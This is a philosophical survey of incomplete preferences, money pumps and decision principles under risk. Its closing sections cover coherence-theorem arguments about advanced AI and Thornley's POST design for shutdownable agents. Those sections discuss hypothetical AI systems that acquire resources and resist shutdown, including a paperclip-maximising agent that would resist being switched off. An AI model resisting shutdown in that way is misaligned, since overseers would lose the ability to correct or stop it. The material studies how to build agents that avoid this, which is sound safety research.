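In general, the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent knows what choices are coming, uses backward induction and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turns down X to choose between Y and Z.

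1. The agent does not disprefer both Y and Z to X, since it would then have kept X.
2. Suppose it disprefers Y to X. The policy tells it to choose Z.
3. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z.
4. But then, by transitivity, it would prefer X to Z as well as to Y, which contradicts step 1.

The policy doesn't prevent an agent from missing a gain. Suppose the agent starts with L, can exchange it for C, and can then exchange C for L+. If it keeps L at the start, it has not chosen anything worse than an option it turned down earlier, but it could have had L+.

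Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, avoids this problem with a rule that compares whole plans. At each node, the agent rules out any plan it considers worse than another still available, and any plan it ranks equally with one it has ruled out. It may then choose any remaining plan that was not previously worse than another remaining plan. Petersen proves that the rule prevents both forced and unforced losses for any agent whose preferences contain no cycle of weak preferences that includes a strict preference. This holds whether the agent makes a new plan at each node or reasons backwards from the end. Without the condition that the chosen plan was not previously worse, backward induction does not always prevent such losses.

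These results are compatible with Gustafsson's claim to have found a forcing pump. Petersen counts an agent as forced only if its preferences alone compel it to accept the loss, whereas Gustafsson's pump also relies on his precaution principle.

One objection is that the policy makes the agent behave as if its preferences were complete. After giving up L+ for C, it will refuse L as reliably as if it preferred C. Petersen, defending a proposal to give artificial agents gaps, replies that the agent was free at the start to follow either of two plans: keep L+, or take C and keep it. A mule that can't compare hay with water has to walk towards one of them, and being able to predict where it will stop once it has set off doesn't mean that it had a preference. John Wentworth, commenting on the article, answers that on this account the agent's preferences are still completed, only at the start,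 and that for some purposes only the agent's actual behaviour matters.

Unforeseen offers are harder to deal with. If the agent gives up L+ for C, expecting this to be its last choice, and someone then offers it L, the policy makes it refuse, although it never planned for this choice. Petersen proves a limit on such restrictions for options that can be sorted into classes, where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. The careers can't be sorted this way, because the agent can compare law at pay 8 with law at pay 11, and law at pay 11 with C, but not law at pay 8 with C. A more general result does apply to them, under which the agent's choice stays open among options that it can't compare with each other, as long as it does not disprefer any of them to another option.

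### Gustafsson's case against looking back

Gustafsson objects to policies of this kind because they make a choice depend on options that are no longer available. At node 2, the agent has lost L+ and can have only C or L, so he thinks that only its preference between those two should matter.

One response is that the agent may care about not being money-pumped, and so prefer C without being exploited to L after being exploited. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about avoiding money pumps for its own sake. Someone who prefers more money is irrational to pay for what they could keep for free, but need not be irrational to pay for something they can no longer have for free.

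Gustafsson accepts that the past can matter when it changes the outcome. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. She has no preference between the children before the toss, but once Abigail wins, she prefers to give the treat to Abigail. Gustafsson attributes this to the mother's concern for fairness, which makes a treat won in a fair toss a different outcome from one given unfairly. He sees no comparable difference between taking L after turning down L+ and taking L when L+ was never on offer.

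The agent might be able to avoid the money pump by binding itself to a plan. Gustafsson replies that this would add an option to the original series of choices. If the agent doesn't have that option, it can't use it, and if it does, we can suppose that binding itself has drawbacks that outweigh the benefits.

The approach most similar to this policy is what he calls the Conservative Approach, on which an agent follows its plan as long as it does not prefer to depart from it. He grants that this would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it, but he doesn't think it does. Suppose the agent plans to end up with L+ and reaches node 4 of the Precaution Money Pump. It never preferred L+ to C−. It presumably rejected C− at the start because the better option C was available, and C no longer is. So he sees nothing irrational in taking C− now.

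This shows at most that an agent with gaps may depart from its plan, not that it has to. According to Gustafsson, neither option at node 4 is irrational, so an agent that keeps L+ there because of a policy is not being irrational. A defender of gaps needs only to show that rational agents can avoid paying, and an agent that knows it follows the policy can expect to avoid paying. Gustafsson would reply that his precaution principle applies even to an agent that is certain of its later choices. But it is hard to believe that an agent must guard against a choice it is certain it will not make, and the dispute depends on whether it must.

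The policy has a more serious problem when an agent has already made a mistake. If the student wrongly stays when both routes are better than staying, the policy forbids him to take the dangerous route on Tuesday, because he has turned down a safer one. Petersen describes the condition about earlier plans as a way to break ties among acceptable options. Read that way, the condition would let the student leave, since leaving is then the only acceptable option.

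The policy also suits an agent with gaps better than one with an indeterminate ranking. Both can use it to avoid ending up with L. But if an agent with an indeterminate ranking has given up L+ for C, the policy makes it keep C even though it prefers L to C on every weight above 0.5. On those weights, giving up L+ was the mistake, and taking L would partly correct it. An agent with gaps doesn't prefer L to C, so keeping C doesn't go against its preferences.

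### The money pump for transitivity

The difference between gaps and indeterminacy also affects the standard argument that rational preferences are transitive. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson (2016) argues that the money pump for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, and works if they must be complete but may be indeterminate. We can reconstruct his reasoning with the souring method he uses in his later book.

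Suppose a different agent definitely prefers L+ to T, a career in teaching, and T to C. Transitivity requires it to prefer L+ to C, but suppose it does not. Suppose too that the pay cuts are small enough that it still prefers both L and L− to T. L+ and C could then be related in three ways.

- The agent prefers C to L+. It then plausibly also prefers C to L, which is worse than L+.
- The agent is indifferent between C and L+. Any souring of L+ breaks the tie, so it prefers C to L.
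- The agent has a gap between C and L+. The gap may survive the souring, so it need not prefer C to L.

In the first two cases, the agent prefers L to T, T to C and C to L. Suppose it starts with L, and an exploiter offers it L− (a worse version of L) at node 1, T at node 2 and C at node 3. Accepting any offer ends the series, and refusing all three leaves the agent with L. At node 3, the agent would take C, which it prefers to L. Expecting this, it would take T at node 2, because it prefers T to C. At node 1, it therefore expects to get T if it refuses L−. It prefers L− to T, so it accepts L−, even though it could have kept L by refusing all three offers.

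If the agent has a gap between C and L, it may refuse C at node 3 and keep L. It prefers L to T and to L−, so it can refuse every offer without acting against any preference. Gustafsson's precaution principles do not change this, because refusing the earlier offers may now lead to something the agent prefers to those offers. The agent has violated transitivity, but this pump does not force it to pay.

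Suppose that preferences must be complete, and that it is indeterminate whether the agent prefers C to L+ or is indifferent between them. On either sharpening it prefers C to L, so that preference is definite and the pump works. There may be a further sharpening on which it prefers L+ to C, but on that sharpening it doesn't violate transitivity. So it is definitely true that if the agent violates transitivity, an exploiter can pump it. The exploiter can use the same offers on every sharpening only if the cuts in pay are small enough that the agent still prefers L− to T on all of them.

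Incomplete preferences may also give an agent a reason to violate transitivity. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (2019), Doody argues that any plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it obeys what he calls the Never Worse Principle, which says that you should not disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative. If he is right, people who accept preferential gaps cannot assume that transitivity survives unchanged when they give up completeness.

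In his later book, Gustafsson therefore argues for completeness first, without using the other axioms, and then uses it as a premise in his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity. If his precaution principle fails, those arguments need other support for completeness. The logic of liking, which Dorr and colleagues appeal to, would provide it, but would also leave no violations of transitivity for a money pump to exploit. The 2016 argument is more useful to someone who thinks that agents can violate completeness and transitivity but rationally ought to satisfy both. That person still needs an argument for completeness that does not rely on a money pump with doubtful premises.

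## Gaps and indeterminacy under risk

An agent with gaps can avoid money pumps by following a policy from one decision to the next. But gaps also cause difficulties within a single decision, when the agent doesn't know what its options will yield.

### Opaque sweetening

Suppose a fair coin has determined which of two closed boxes holds L and which holds C, and the agent can't see inside. Someone then adds 0.5 to the pay of the career in one box, whichever career that is. We'll call that box the sweetened box and the other the plain box, and write C+ for the clarinet career with pay 4.5. Philosophers call cases like this opaque sweetening and trace the puzzle to *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010).

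| Coin | Sweetened box | Plain box | Sweetened box is preferred when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | L+ | C | above 8/17 (about 0.47) |
| Tails | C+ | L | below 8/15 (about 0.53) |

An agent with gaps in its preferences has no preference between the contents of the boxes, however the coin landed. Yet the expected utility of the sweetened box is 6 + 0.5w and that of the plain box is 6, so the sweetened box's is higher at every weight.

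Hare gives arguments both for requiring the agent to take the sweetened box and for permitting it to take either. Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, sets out one argument of each kind. One argument for requiring the sweetened box uses a third box that holds L on heads and C on tails. The sweetened box is better than this one however the coin lands, because the agent prefers L+ to L and C+ to C. The third box offers the same careers as the plain box, with the same chances, so the agent should be indifferent between them. It should therefore prefer the sweetened box to the plain one.

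The argument for permitting either box relies on what Hare calls Recognition: if there is no state in which you prefer what one option yields to what the other yields, you may take either. Lederman attributes versions of this principle to Miriam Schoenfield and to Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield. Schoenfield objects that people who say we must take the sweetened box are requiring a choice that we are certain will bring no improvement in value, and she accuses them of an "expected-value fetish". Lederman is convinced by Ralf Bader's reply that this requirement follows from stochastic dominance alone. This is the principle that we should prefer a lottery that improves our chances of getting something at least as good as any given outcome, and people with many different attitudes to risk accept it.

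Hare also describes, but rejects, a theory that would permit choosing the plain box. Under this theory, deferentialism, an agent may choose an option if it comes out best when we evaluate each state with one of the agent's utility functions, which can differ between states. If we use the utility function with weight 0.42 for heads and the one with weight 0.58 for tails, the plain box is worth 6.32 either way, while the sweetened box is worth 5.89 on heads and 5.97 on tails.

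We can illustrate another of Lederman's objections to Recognition with two gambles on the same coin. Only pay varies in one, and only fulfilment varies in the other.

| Coin | Pay gamble | Fulfilment gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Pay 4, fulfilment 6 | Pay 6, fulfilment 4.2 |
| Tails | Pay 8, fulfilment 6 | Pay 6, fulfilment 8.2 |

The agent has a gap between the two results on heads and another on tails, so Recognition permits either gamble. But both gambles average 6 for pay, while the fulfilment gamble averages 6.2 for fulfilment and the pay gamble averages 6. Someone risk-neutral in each feature should value each gamble at its average, and so should prefer the fulfilment gamble. This is a serious problem for Recognition, because the agent can evaluate each gamble without trading pay against fulfilment.

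These problems don't arise for an agent whose ranking is indeterminate but complete. Whatever weight pay is given, the sweetened box holds the preferred career on heads, on tails or on both, so Recognition doesn't apply, and the agent definitely prefers the sweetened box. We can't defend the plain box by using one weight for heads and another for tails, because the coin doesn't affect how much the agent cares about pay, and so each sharpening uses the same weight in both states.

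### The Never Worse Principle

Doody's Never Worse Principle forbids preferring one option to another that never does worse than it. We can use the careers to show how this principle conflicts with transitivity. Suppose there are three equally likely states.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | L+ | C+ | L | (16 + 5w)/3 |
| Y | L | C | L+ | (16 + 4.5w)/3 |
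| Z | C | L | L | (16 + 4w)/3 |

1. X and Y yield the same kind of career in each state. X pays 0.5 more in two states and 0.5 less in one, so an agent who is neutral about risk in pay prefers X to Y.
2. Y and Z each give a one-third chance of C and a one-third chance of L. With the remaining third, Y gives L+ and Z gives L, so the agent prefers Y to Z.
3. The agent has a gap between X and Z in states 1 and 2, and they yield the same career in state 3. Z therefore never does worse than X, and the principle says that the agent should not prefer X to Z.
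4. Transitivity says that it should.

Doody adds that the money pump against intransitive preferences is more serious than the one against incomplete preferences. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody develops Hare's puzzle into an impossibility result, showing that no decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences can satisfy all of a short list of plausible constraints.

A related principle is to prefer any option that does better in some state and never does worse. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, warn that it leads to cycles when some outcomes are incomparable, a point they credit to William MacAskill. An option written (L, C) yields L on heads and C on tails, and L− and C− are the same careers with 0.5 less pay. For example, the principle ranks (L, L−) above (L−, C), (L−, C) above (C, C−), (C, C−) above (C−, L), and (C−, L) above (L, L−).

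Both principles are harmless if the ranking is complete on every sharpening. At any weight, Z does worse than X in state 1 or state 2, so the Never Worse Principle doesn't apply to it. In the cycle, at any weight, at least one option does worse in some state than the option it is supposed to beat.

### Negative Dominance and Independence

People who take the sweetened box must reject Recognition, but they can still accept a weaker principle that Lederman calls Negative Dominance:

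If an agent prefers lottery f to lottery g, it prefers some possible outcome of f to some possible outcome of g.

This principle compares every outcome of one lottery with every outcome of the other, whatever states they occur in. It allows a preference for the sweetened box, because L+ is preferred to L, although the two never occur in the same state. The rationale is that an agent ends up with an outcome, not a lottery, so if it has no special liking for gambles, only a preference among outcomes could explain why it prefers one lottery to another. If preferences are complete, the principle forbids only preferring f to g when every outcome of g is at least as preferred as every outcome of f. Lederman observes that this restriction holds in every reasonable theory of complete preferences.

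An agent with gaps who ranks prospects by expected utility at every weight violates Negative Dominance. It prefers a fair coin toss between careers L and C over career M, which scores 5.9 on both features, even though it has a gap between M and L and another between M and C.

Lederman shows that this conflict arises even from assumptions weaker than expected utility. His argument requires Independence and the assumption that the agent values a lottery at its average when only one feature varies. His example is Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks, but the argument also works for careers. It is easiest to follow with a more undecided agent than ours, one whose weight on pay could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The pair (9, 5) denotes a career with pay 9 and fulfilment 5.

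1. A toss between (9, 5) and (1, 5) averages (5, 5), and so does a toss between (5, 9) and (5, 1). The agent is indifferent between each toss and (5, 5).
2. By Independence, it is also indifferent between (5, 5) and a lottery that gives each of those four careers a chance of one in four.
3. Improve the lottery by raising (1, 5) to (1, 9) and (5, 1) to (9, 1). The agent prefers the improved lottery to (5, 5).
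4. The improved lottery is an equal mixture of two tosses. One is between (1, 9) and (5, 9), which average (3, 9), and the other is between (9, 5) and (9, 1), which average (9, 3).
5. By Independence, the agent is indifferent between the improved lottery and a toss between (3, 9) and (9, 3). It therefore prefers that toss to (5, 5).
6. But (9, 3) beats (5, 5) only at weights above 1/3, and (3, 9) beats it only at weights below 2/3. The agent has a gap in each case, so Negative Dominance says that it should not prefer the toss.

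For weights from 0.4 to 0.6, these particular careers don't produce a conflict, because (9, 3) and (3, 9) are both definitely better than (5, 5). Lederman also shows that a similar proof works for an agent who is averse to risk or gains less from each extra unit of pay, as long as every lottery in which only one feature varies is exactly as good as some sure outcome.

Someone who believes in gaps could keep Negative Dominance and give up Independence. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance is consistent with a fairly strong theory that includes stochastic dominance and on which a lottery is worth the average value of its outcomes whenever the agent can compare them all. Anyone who accepts such a theory has to reject step 2 or, more plausibly, step 5. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman finds neither option appealing without an explanation of why Independence should fail there. Familiar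 objections to Independence appeal to risk aversion, which defenders of those objections usually say rationality permits but does not require. Here Independence would have to fail even for someone neutral about risk.

The other option is to keep Independence and give up Negative Dominance. Lederman thinks this makes some patterns of choice look bizarre. Suppose an agent with gaps may choose any of L, C and M when all three are available. We then replace that offer with a choice between M and a coin toss that yields L or C. The agent must now take the toss, although it has no interest in coin tosses and was free to choose M over both L and C.

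Lederman notes that a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi would avoid this pattern. Like Best on some, Levi's rule already excludes M from the three-way choice, because M is not best at any weight. But Lederman finds it implausible that M could be permissible against L alone and against C alone, but not against both. This complaint is reasonable if the agent has gaps, since the agent then prefers neither career to M. If the ranking is indeterminate, we should expect this result, because at every weight the agent prefers at least one of L and C to M.

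Negative Dominance is therefore true on every sharpening, and so is Independence if each sharpening ranks prospects by expected utility. The conflict depends on the claim that the agent prefers neither L nor C to M, which is false at every weight. Negative Dominance would also hold on complete sharpenings that allow risk aversion, because it needs only the weak dominance principle, but Independence might fail. If some sharpenings had gaps, the conflict would return. For example, a sharpening that ranks one option above another only if the first wins at every weight from 0.46 to 0.54 has gaps between L and M and between C and M, but still ranks the toss above M.

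### The dominance argument against incomparability

Tarsney and colleagues use Negative Dominance to argue that betterness is complete. In their example, a coin flip determines the lives of two people, whom we can call Ann and Ben.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Ann gets L, Ben gets C | Ann gets C, Ben gets L |
| Together | Ann gets L+, Ben gets L | Ann gets C, Ben gets C |

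In both lotteries, each person has an even chance of a law career and an even chance of C. Together improves Ann's law career and leaves Ben's prospects unchanged. Personal Good is the paper's principle that a lottery is better overall if it improves someone's prospects in the sense of stochastic dominance and leaves everyone else's at least as good. It applies only when each person has the same chance of existing in both lotteries. By this principle, Together is better overall.

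Suppose that L and C are incomparable. If two outcomes differ only in whether Ben has L or C, it seems they should be incomparable too, and a small enough improvement for Ann should not change this. Each possible outcome of Together is then incomparable with each possible outcome of Separate, so Negative Dominance implies that Together is not better than Separate. To keep both principles, we have to deny that L and C are incomparable.

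The argument extends beyond careers. If we replace C with never existing, it counts against the view that adding a person within a neutral range of well-being makes the world neither better nor worse. If we replace Ann and Ben with groups of people, it counts against incomparability that arises from trade-offs between values such as total well-being and equality. The revised version, *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, uses the argument against many forms of moral and prudential incompleteness.

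One reply is to reject Personal Good. People who care about equality of outcome have reasons to reject it, since they may prefer a lottery that gives everyone the same result to one that gives each person slightly better prospects but leaves them unequal. Bader, who noticed the puzzle independently, told Tarsney and colleagues that he would reject Personal Good. They answer that these egalitarian reasons have no obvious connection with incomparability. They think it more natural for believers in incomparability to reject Negative Dominance, especially those who take incomparability to be indeterminacy between complete rankings.

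Someone who takes that view can keep Negative Dominance for "better" itself. Suppose we add Ann's and Ben's utilities at each weight. Separate always totals 12. Together totals 8 + 8.5w on heads, which is more than 12 when w is above 8/17, and 16 − 8w on tails, which is more than 12 when w is below 0.5. So on every sharpening, at least one outcome of Together is better than both outcomes of Separate. But this person has to reject a version of Negative Dominance about what is *definitely* better.

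The two principles can conflict even when values are complete. Tarsney and colleagues describe a lottery with infinitely many states, each two-thirds as likely as the one before, and a series of groups that double in size. In the first state, only the first group exists, and each later state adds the next group. The newest group always has bad lives, worth −1 each, and all the earlier groups have good lives, worth +1 each. Everyone who exists has a two-thirds chance of a good life, yet the total in every state is −1. Reversing the signs gives everyone a one-third chance of a good life and makes every total +1. Personal Good implies that the first lottery is better, but Negative Dominance rules this out if we rank outcomes by total well-being. At least one of the principles must therefore have exceptions, which weakens the case for using both to rule out gaps.

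Lederman regards his own puzzle as only weak evidence for completeness. He suggests that "better" expresses one relation between outcomes and another between gambles, and that the second could have problems that cast no doubt on the first. He also argues that if betterness is incomplete, rationality doesn't require complete preferences. Knowing that neither of two options is better, and that they are not equally good, gives someone no reason to form a preference between them.

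### The principles restated with "definitely"

An agent with an indeterminate ranking satisfies Recognition, the Never Worse Principle and Negative Dominance on every sharpening. But all three fail if we put "definitely" in front of each comparison. For Negative Dominance, the restated principle would be:

If an agent definitely prefers f to g, there is some outcome of f that it definitely prefers to some outcome of g.

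The agent definitely prefers the toss to M, but does not definitely prefer L to M or C to M. Similarly, it definitely prefers the sweetened box, although it does not definitely prefer the contents in any state. It also definitely prefers X to Z, although Z does not definitely do worse in any state.

Independence still holds under the same change. If X is at least as preferred as Y on every sharpening, this remains true when the same prospect is mixed into both, and the converse also holds. Statewise dominance holds too, since an option that is definitely preferred in every state is definitely preferred overall. Under each of the principles that fail, a lack of preferences between outcomes implies a lack of preference between lotteries. But two comparisons can each fail to be definitely true even though no single sharpening makes both false, as in the small-improvement argument.

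Schoenfield's complaint applies in a weaker form. An agent who gives up M for the toss knows that it will end up with a career it does not definitely prefer to M. But the toss is worth taking because its average gain over M is 0.1 at every weight. At weight 0.42, C is better than M by 0.42 and L is worse by 0.22. At weight 0.58, these figures are swapped. Schoenfield's objection would require the agent to be certain of gaining nothing, but at every weight one of the two careers is better than M. So the failure of the restated principles doesn't seem to be a serious problem.

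Lederman considers a similar explanation for people whose preferences are incomplete because they prefer one option to another only when it is definitely better. Such a person would prefer the toss to M without preferring either of its outcomes to M, and so would violate Negative Dominance. Lederman thinks that caring about definite betterness "just doesn't seem so bad", but he wants to know why the toss should be definitely better when neither of its outcomes is. The calculation above explains why if every sharpening ranks prospects by expected utility. If the toss were worth less than 5.9 on some sufficiently risk-averse sharpening, it would not be definitely better.

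On this explanation, someone can be excused for having a real gap in their preferences when it is vague which option is better. Lederman points out that many defenders of incomplete preferences can't use this excuse, because they also believe that betterness itself has gaps.

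## Coherence theorems and artificial agents

Philosophers who defend completeness usually treat it as a standard of rationality. Some writers on AI safety use it, along with related axioms, to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Their argument relies on the idea of a dominated strategy. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. An agent that trades L+ for C, and then C for L, follows a dominated strategy, because it could have kept L+.

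1. According to certain "coherence theorems", an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So they will act as if they were maximising expected utility.

Steve Omohundro sketched an early version of this argument, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. People who accept the conclusion often infer that such agents will try to acquire resources and will resist being shut down.

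### What the theorems assume and prove

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that there are no coherence theorems. He examined the theorems that people cite for the first premise and concluded that none establishes it.

| Theorem | What it assumes | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Complete preferences over lotteries with known probabilities, plus the other three axioms | A utility function represents the agent as maximising expected utility |
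| Savage | Complete preferences over acts, plus further axioms | Probabilities and utilities together represent the agent in this way |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Complete preferences over propositions, plus further axioms | Much the same, for an agent that ranks propositions |
| Complete class | A utility for every outcome, and so complete preferences over outcomes | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero |

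None of the first three theorems involves dominated strategies. Connecting their axioms with losses requires money-pump arguments, which rely on debatable assumptions about how agents choose. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's credences, not its preferences.

The complete class theorem does concern dominance. Suppose a policy specifies which career the agent takes if a coin lands heads and which if it lands tails. If every career has a utility, we can plot each policy as a point, with its utility on heads along one axis and on tails along the other. Since the agent can randomise between policies, the available points fill a region with no dents. We can draw a straight line through any undominated point so that no available point lies beyond the line. The slope of the line gives probabilities for heads and tails, and the policy at that point maximises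 expected utility given those probabilities.

Thornley points out that this proof fails at the first step for an agent with preferential gaps. L and C have no single utility for such an agent, so we can't plot its policies as points or draw the line.

### Replies to Thornley

Some critics thought that Thornley had confused representation theorems with coherence theorems, and that only dominance matters. One suggested that he had merely shown what an agent needs to avoid dominated strategies: either all the axioms, or all but completeness together with foresight, backward induction and a policy about options it has already turned down. The critic took this as a sign that the axioms reflect something simple that nearly all advanced agents will have. Thornley accepted these requirements and agreed that an agent with a single gap in its preferences is very close to an expected-utility maximiser,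 but replied that an agent can have any number of gaps and may then behave quite differently.

This reply could support a forecast about which agents people are likely to build, but it doesn't support the first premise, which is about every agent that fails to maximise expected utility.

Another critic tried to supply the missing axioms with money pumps. If an agent's preferences form a cycle, we can charge it a penny for each exchange around the cycle. If it has a preferential gap between two goods, we can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a cycle, since it has no preference against either swap. Adding these pumps to the complete class theorem would give us a coherence theorem.

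Thornley answered that the first pump rules out only cycles, which is weaker than requiring transitivity. The second assumes that the agent will accept any swap across a gap, but an agent that refuses anything worse than what it has turned down will refuse some of these swaps. The critic asked for an example of an agent that is incoherent but not dominated, and complained that a rock would qualify because it wants nothing. Thornley replied that we can represent a rock as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. The agent choosing between careers is a better example. It definitely wants more pay and more fulfilment, but its preferences have gaps, and under the policy it either keeps L+ or takes C and keeps it.

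The policy does require foresight, and Thornley later became less confident that we should assume it when predicting what artificial agents will do. Suppose an agent prefers L+ to teaching and teaching to C, but has a gap between L+ and C, which violates transitivity. Offered L+ or C, it may pick C. It will then pay a little to switch to teaching and a little more to switch to L+, which it could have had for nothing. An agent that foresaw these offers would take L+ at once. Thornley concluded that we may have some reason to expect transitive preferences after all, but this pump gives no reason to expect complete ones.

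A third commenter proposed a weaker theorem, under which an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences acts as if it rolled a die to select a utility function and then followed that function throughout. Thornley thought this roughly matched a known result. But an agent with incomplete preferences may choose M from L, C and M, and no roll of the die would lead to that choice because M is not the best option at any weight.

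### Committing to a completion

John Wentworth once held that a system with incomplete preferences need not follow a dominated strategy. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that such a system does follow one, because it could do better by committing in advance to more complete preferences.

In their example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza and receive random offers to exchange it for another. They accept an offer only if both prefer the new pizza.

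| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any trade of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any trade of anchovy for pepperoni, so the pair can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They could agree to give up these two vetoes.

The agreement may need to be randomized. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and a three-in-four chance that they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes entirely, David's expected utility falls from 2.5 to 2.25, because he loses anchovy too often. If John gives up his veto entirely but David gives up his only with probability one-third, the chance of ending up with anchovy stays at three-quarters, and the remaining one-quarter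 chance is of pepperoni instead of mushroom. David's expected utility then rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any system that prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. Some random way of ranking C against A and B leaves the chance of C unchanged and moves probability from A to B. If there is no such trio, a utility function already represents the system. They conclude that only utility maximisers have no incentive to change their preferences. They present the argument as a sketch and list several problems with it. For example, the friends in their example ignore future offers when they trade but consider them when they make the agreement, and friends with different beliefs about future offers may find no agreement that both like.

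The gain also depends on what the system does when it lacks a preference between options. John and David always keep the pizza they have. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, instead supposes that an agent chooses at random. Such an agent would not get stuck with mushroom, although it might drift from pepperoni to anchovy and then to mushroom unless it followed a plan. Thornley answers the worry that agents will complete their preferences by arguing that they can make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers call this irrational, but he thinks that hardly matters to an engineer, who only needs to know whether an agent can do it.

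In the pizza case, the friends could secure the gain by comparing whole plans and rejecting the one with the vetoes. When offers are random, however, a good plan has to specify which exchanges to accept in each situation, and such a plan may be hard to distinguish from Wentworth and Lorell's completed ranking. The incentive also applies only to exchanges that lead to a gain. If nobody will ever offer the agent anything but L and C, it gains nothing by ranking them.

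### Whether AI systems will avoid exploitation

Even if agents with gaps in their preferences were open to exploitation, advanced AI systems might not be under much pressure to remove that vulnerability. Adam Bales (2025), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, discusses systems that roughly match humans at cognitive tasks and rejects each step of the argument that they will act like expected-utility maximisers.

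Bales grants that there are exploitation arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but finds none for continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any chance, however small, of some terrible outcome. This may be odd, but the agent avoids a risk in return for its penny, so it is not guaranteed a loss.

Bales expects developers and competition to make AI systems more capable, and accepts that this will tend to make them less exploitable. But immunity to money pumps helps only if others know the system's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to offer. Exploiters could also use fraud or threats, which work just as well against a perfect expected-utility maximiser. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences.

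Making an AI system immune to exploitation also takes effort that developers could spend on making it better at finance, and exact maximisation is computationally intractable if the system distinguishes enough possible states of the world. A system that designs its own successor has a further reason not to give it transitive preferences. If the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, such a successor might pay to get A instead of C, which the system would regard as worse than useless.

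Bales also argues that the conclusion alone does not let us predict a system's behaviour, because we would also need to know what sort of utility function the system has. Someone who pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple can be maximising a utility function that values each item differently at different times. Bales ends with the weaker claim that the pressure to avoid exploitation will push AI systems towards expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations they often meet. This is compatible with gaps that nobody has much opportunity to exploit.

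### Designs that rely on gaps

Thornley wants to give artificial agents gaps in their preferences, an idea he first set out in *The Shutdown Problem*. He calls a possible life of an agent a trajectory, and its length is the time until someone shuts the agent down. An agent with complete preferences will almost always care about this length. Even if it is indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one, slightly improving either makes the agent prefer that one, and it may then resist shutdown or seek it.

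Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. He calls this condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). Unlike the gap between law and the clarinet, which closes when law pays 10, a gap between a short trajectory and a long one can't be closed by any improvement.

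Thornley argues that such an agent would not choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it. He claims that a competent agent never treats any length as impossible, so its actions only change how likely each length is. He also assumes that an agent with no preference between several prospects prefers not to give anything up to shift probability from one to another. For example, someone with no preference among the flavours on a prize wheel won't bribe the ice-cream seller to bias the wheel. Given this premise and a version of POST for lotteries, the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between lengths, a property Thornley calls Neutrality.

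In his example, an agent that cares only about making paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it.

| Action | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) |

Resisting shutdown yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing it yields 1.2, so an agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist. A neutral agent compares the actions at each length separately, finds that allowing shutdown does better at both, and allows it. Under further conditions, a neutral agent can rank all the lotteries it will face in practice, so Thornley says its preferences are complete in deployment.

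Gaps do not produce this result without the premise about costly shifts. If the agent with a gap between L and C compares prospects at every weight, it does not prefer an even chance of L or C to a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of C− and a 10 per cent chance of L−, because at weight 0.42 the even chance is worth 6 and the other lottery is worth about 6.05.

Neutrality also conflicts with independence. Suppose one lottery gives a 90 per cent chance of an improved short trajectory and a 10 per cent chance of a long one, while a second gives a 10 per cent chance of the original short trajectory and a 90 per cent chance of the same long one. A neutral agent prefers the first lottery. Both lotteries include at least a 10 per cent chance of the long trajectory, and independence requires the preference to remain when that shared chance is removed. The agent must then prefer the improved short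 trajectory for certain to a lottery between the original short trajectory and the long one. But these options do not allow the same trajectory lengths, so the agent has no preference between them. The design therefore needs agents that violate two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried out a training method on simple agents that collect coins in a small grid. Pressing a button in the grid delays shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices, and its reward for a coin of value c is

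λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is between 0 and 1, i is the number of the current round, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect at this length. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent chose the short one in the first two rounds. In the third round, the multiplier is 0.9 for the short length and about 1.11 for the long one. Since the agent can't remember which length is due, it does best by choosing at random between lengths and then collecting as much as it can.

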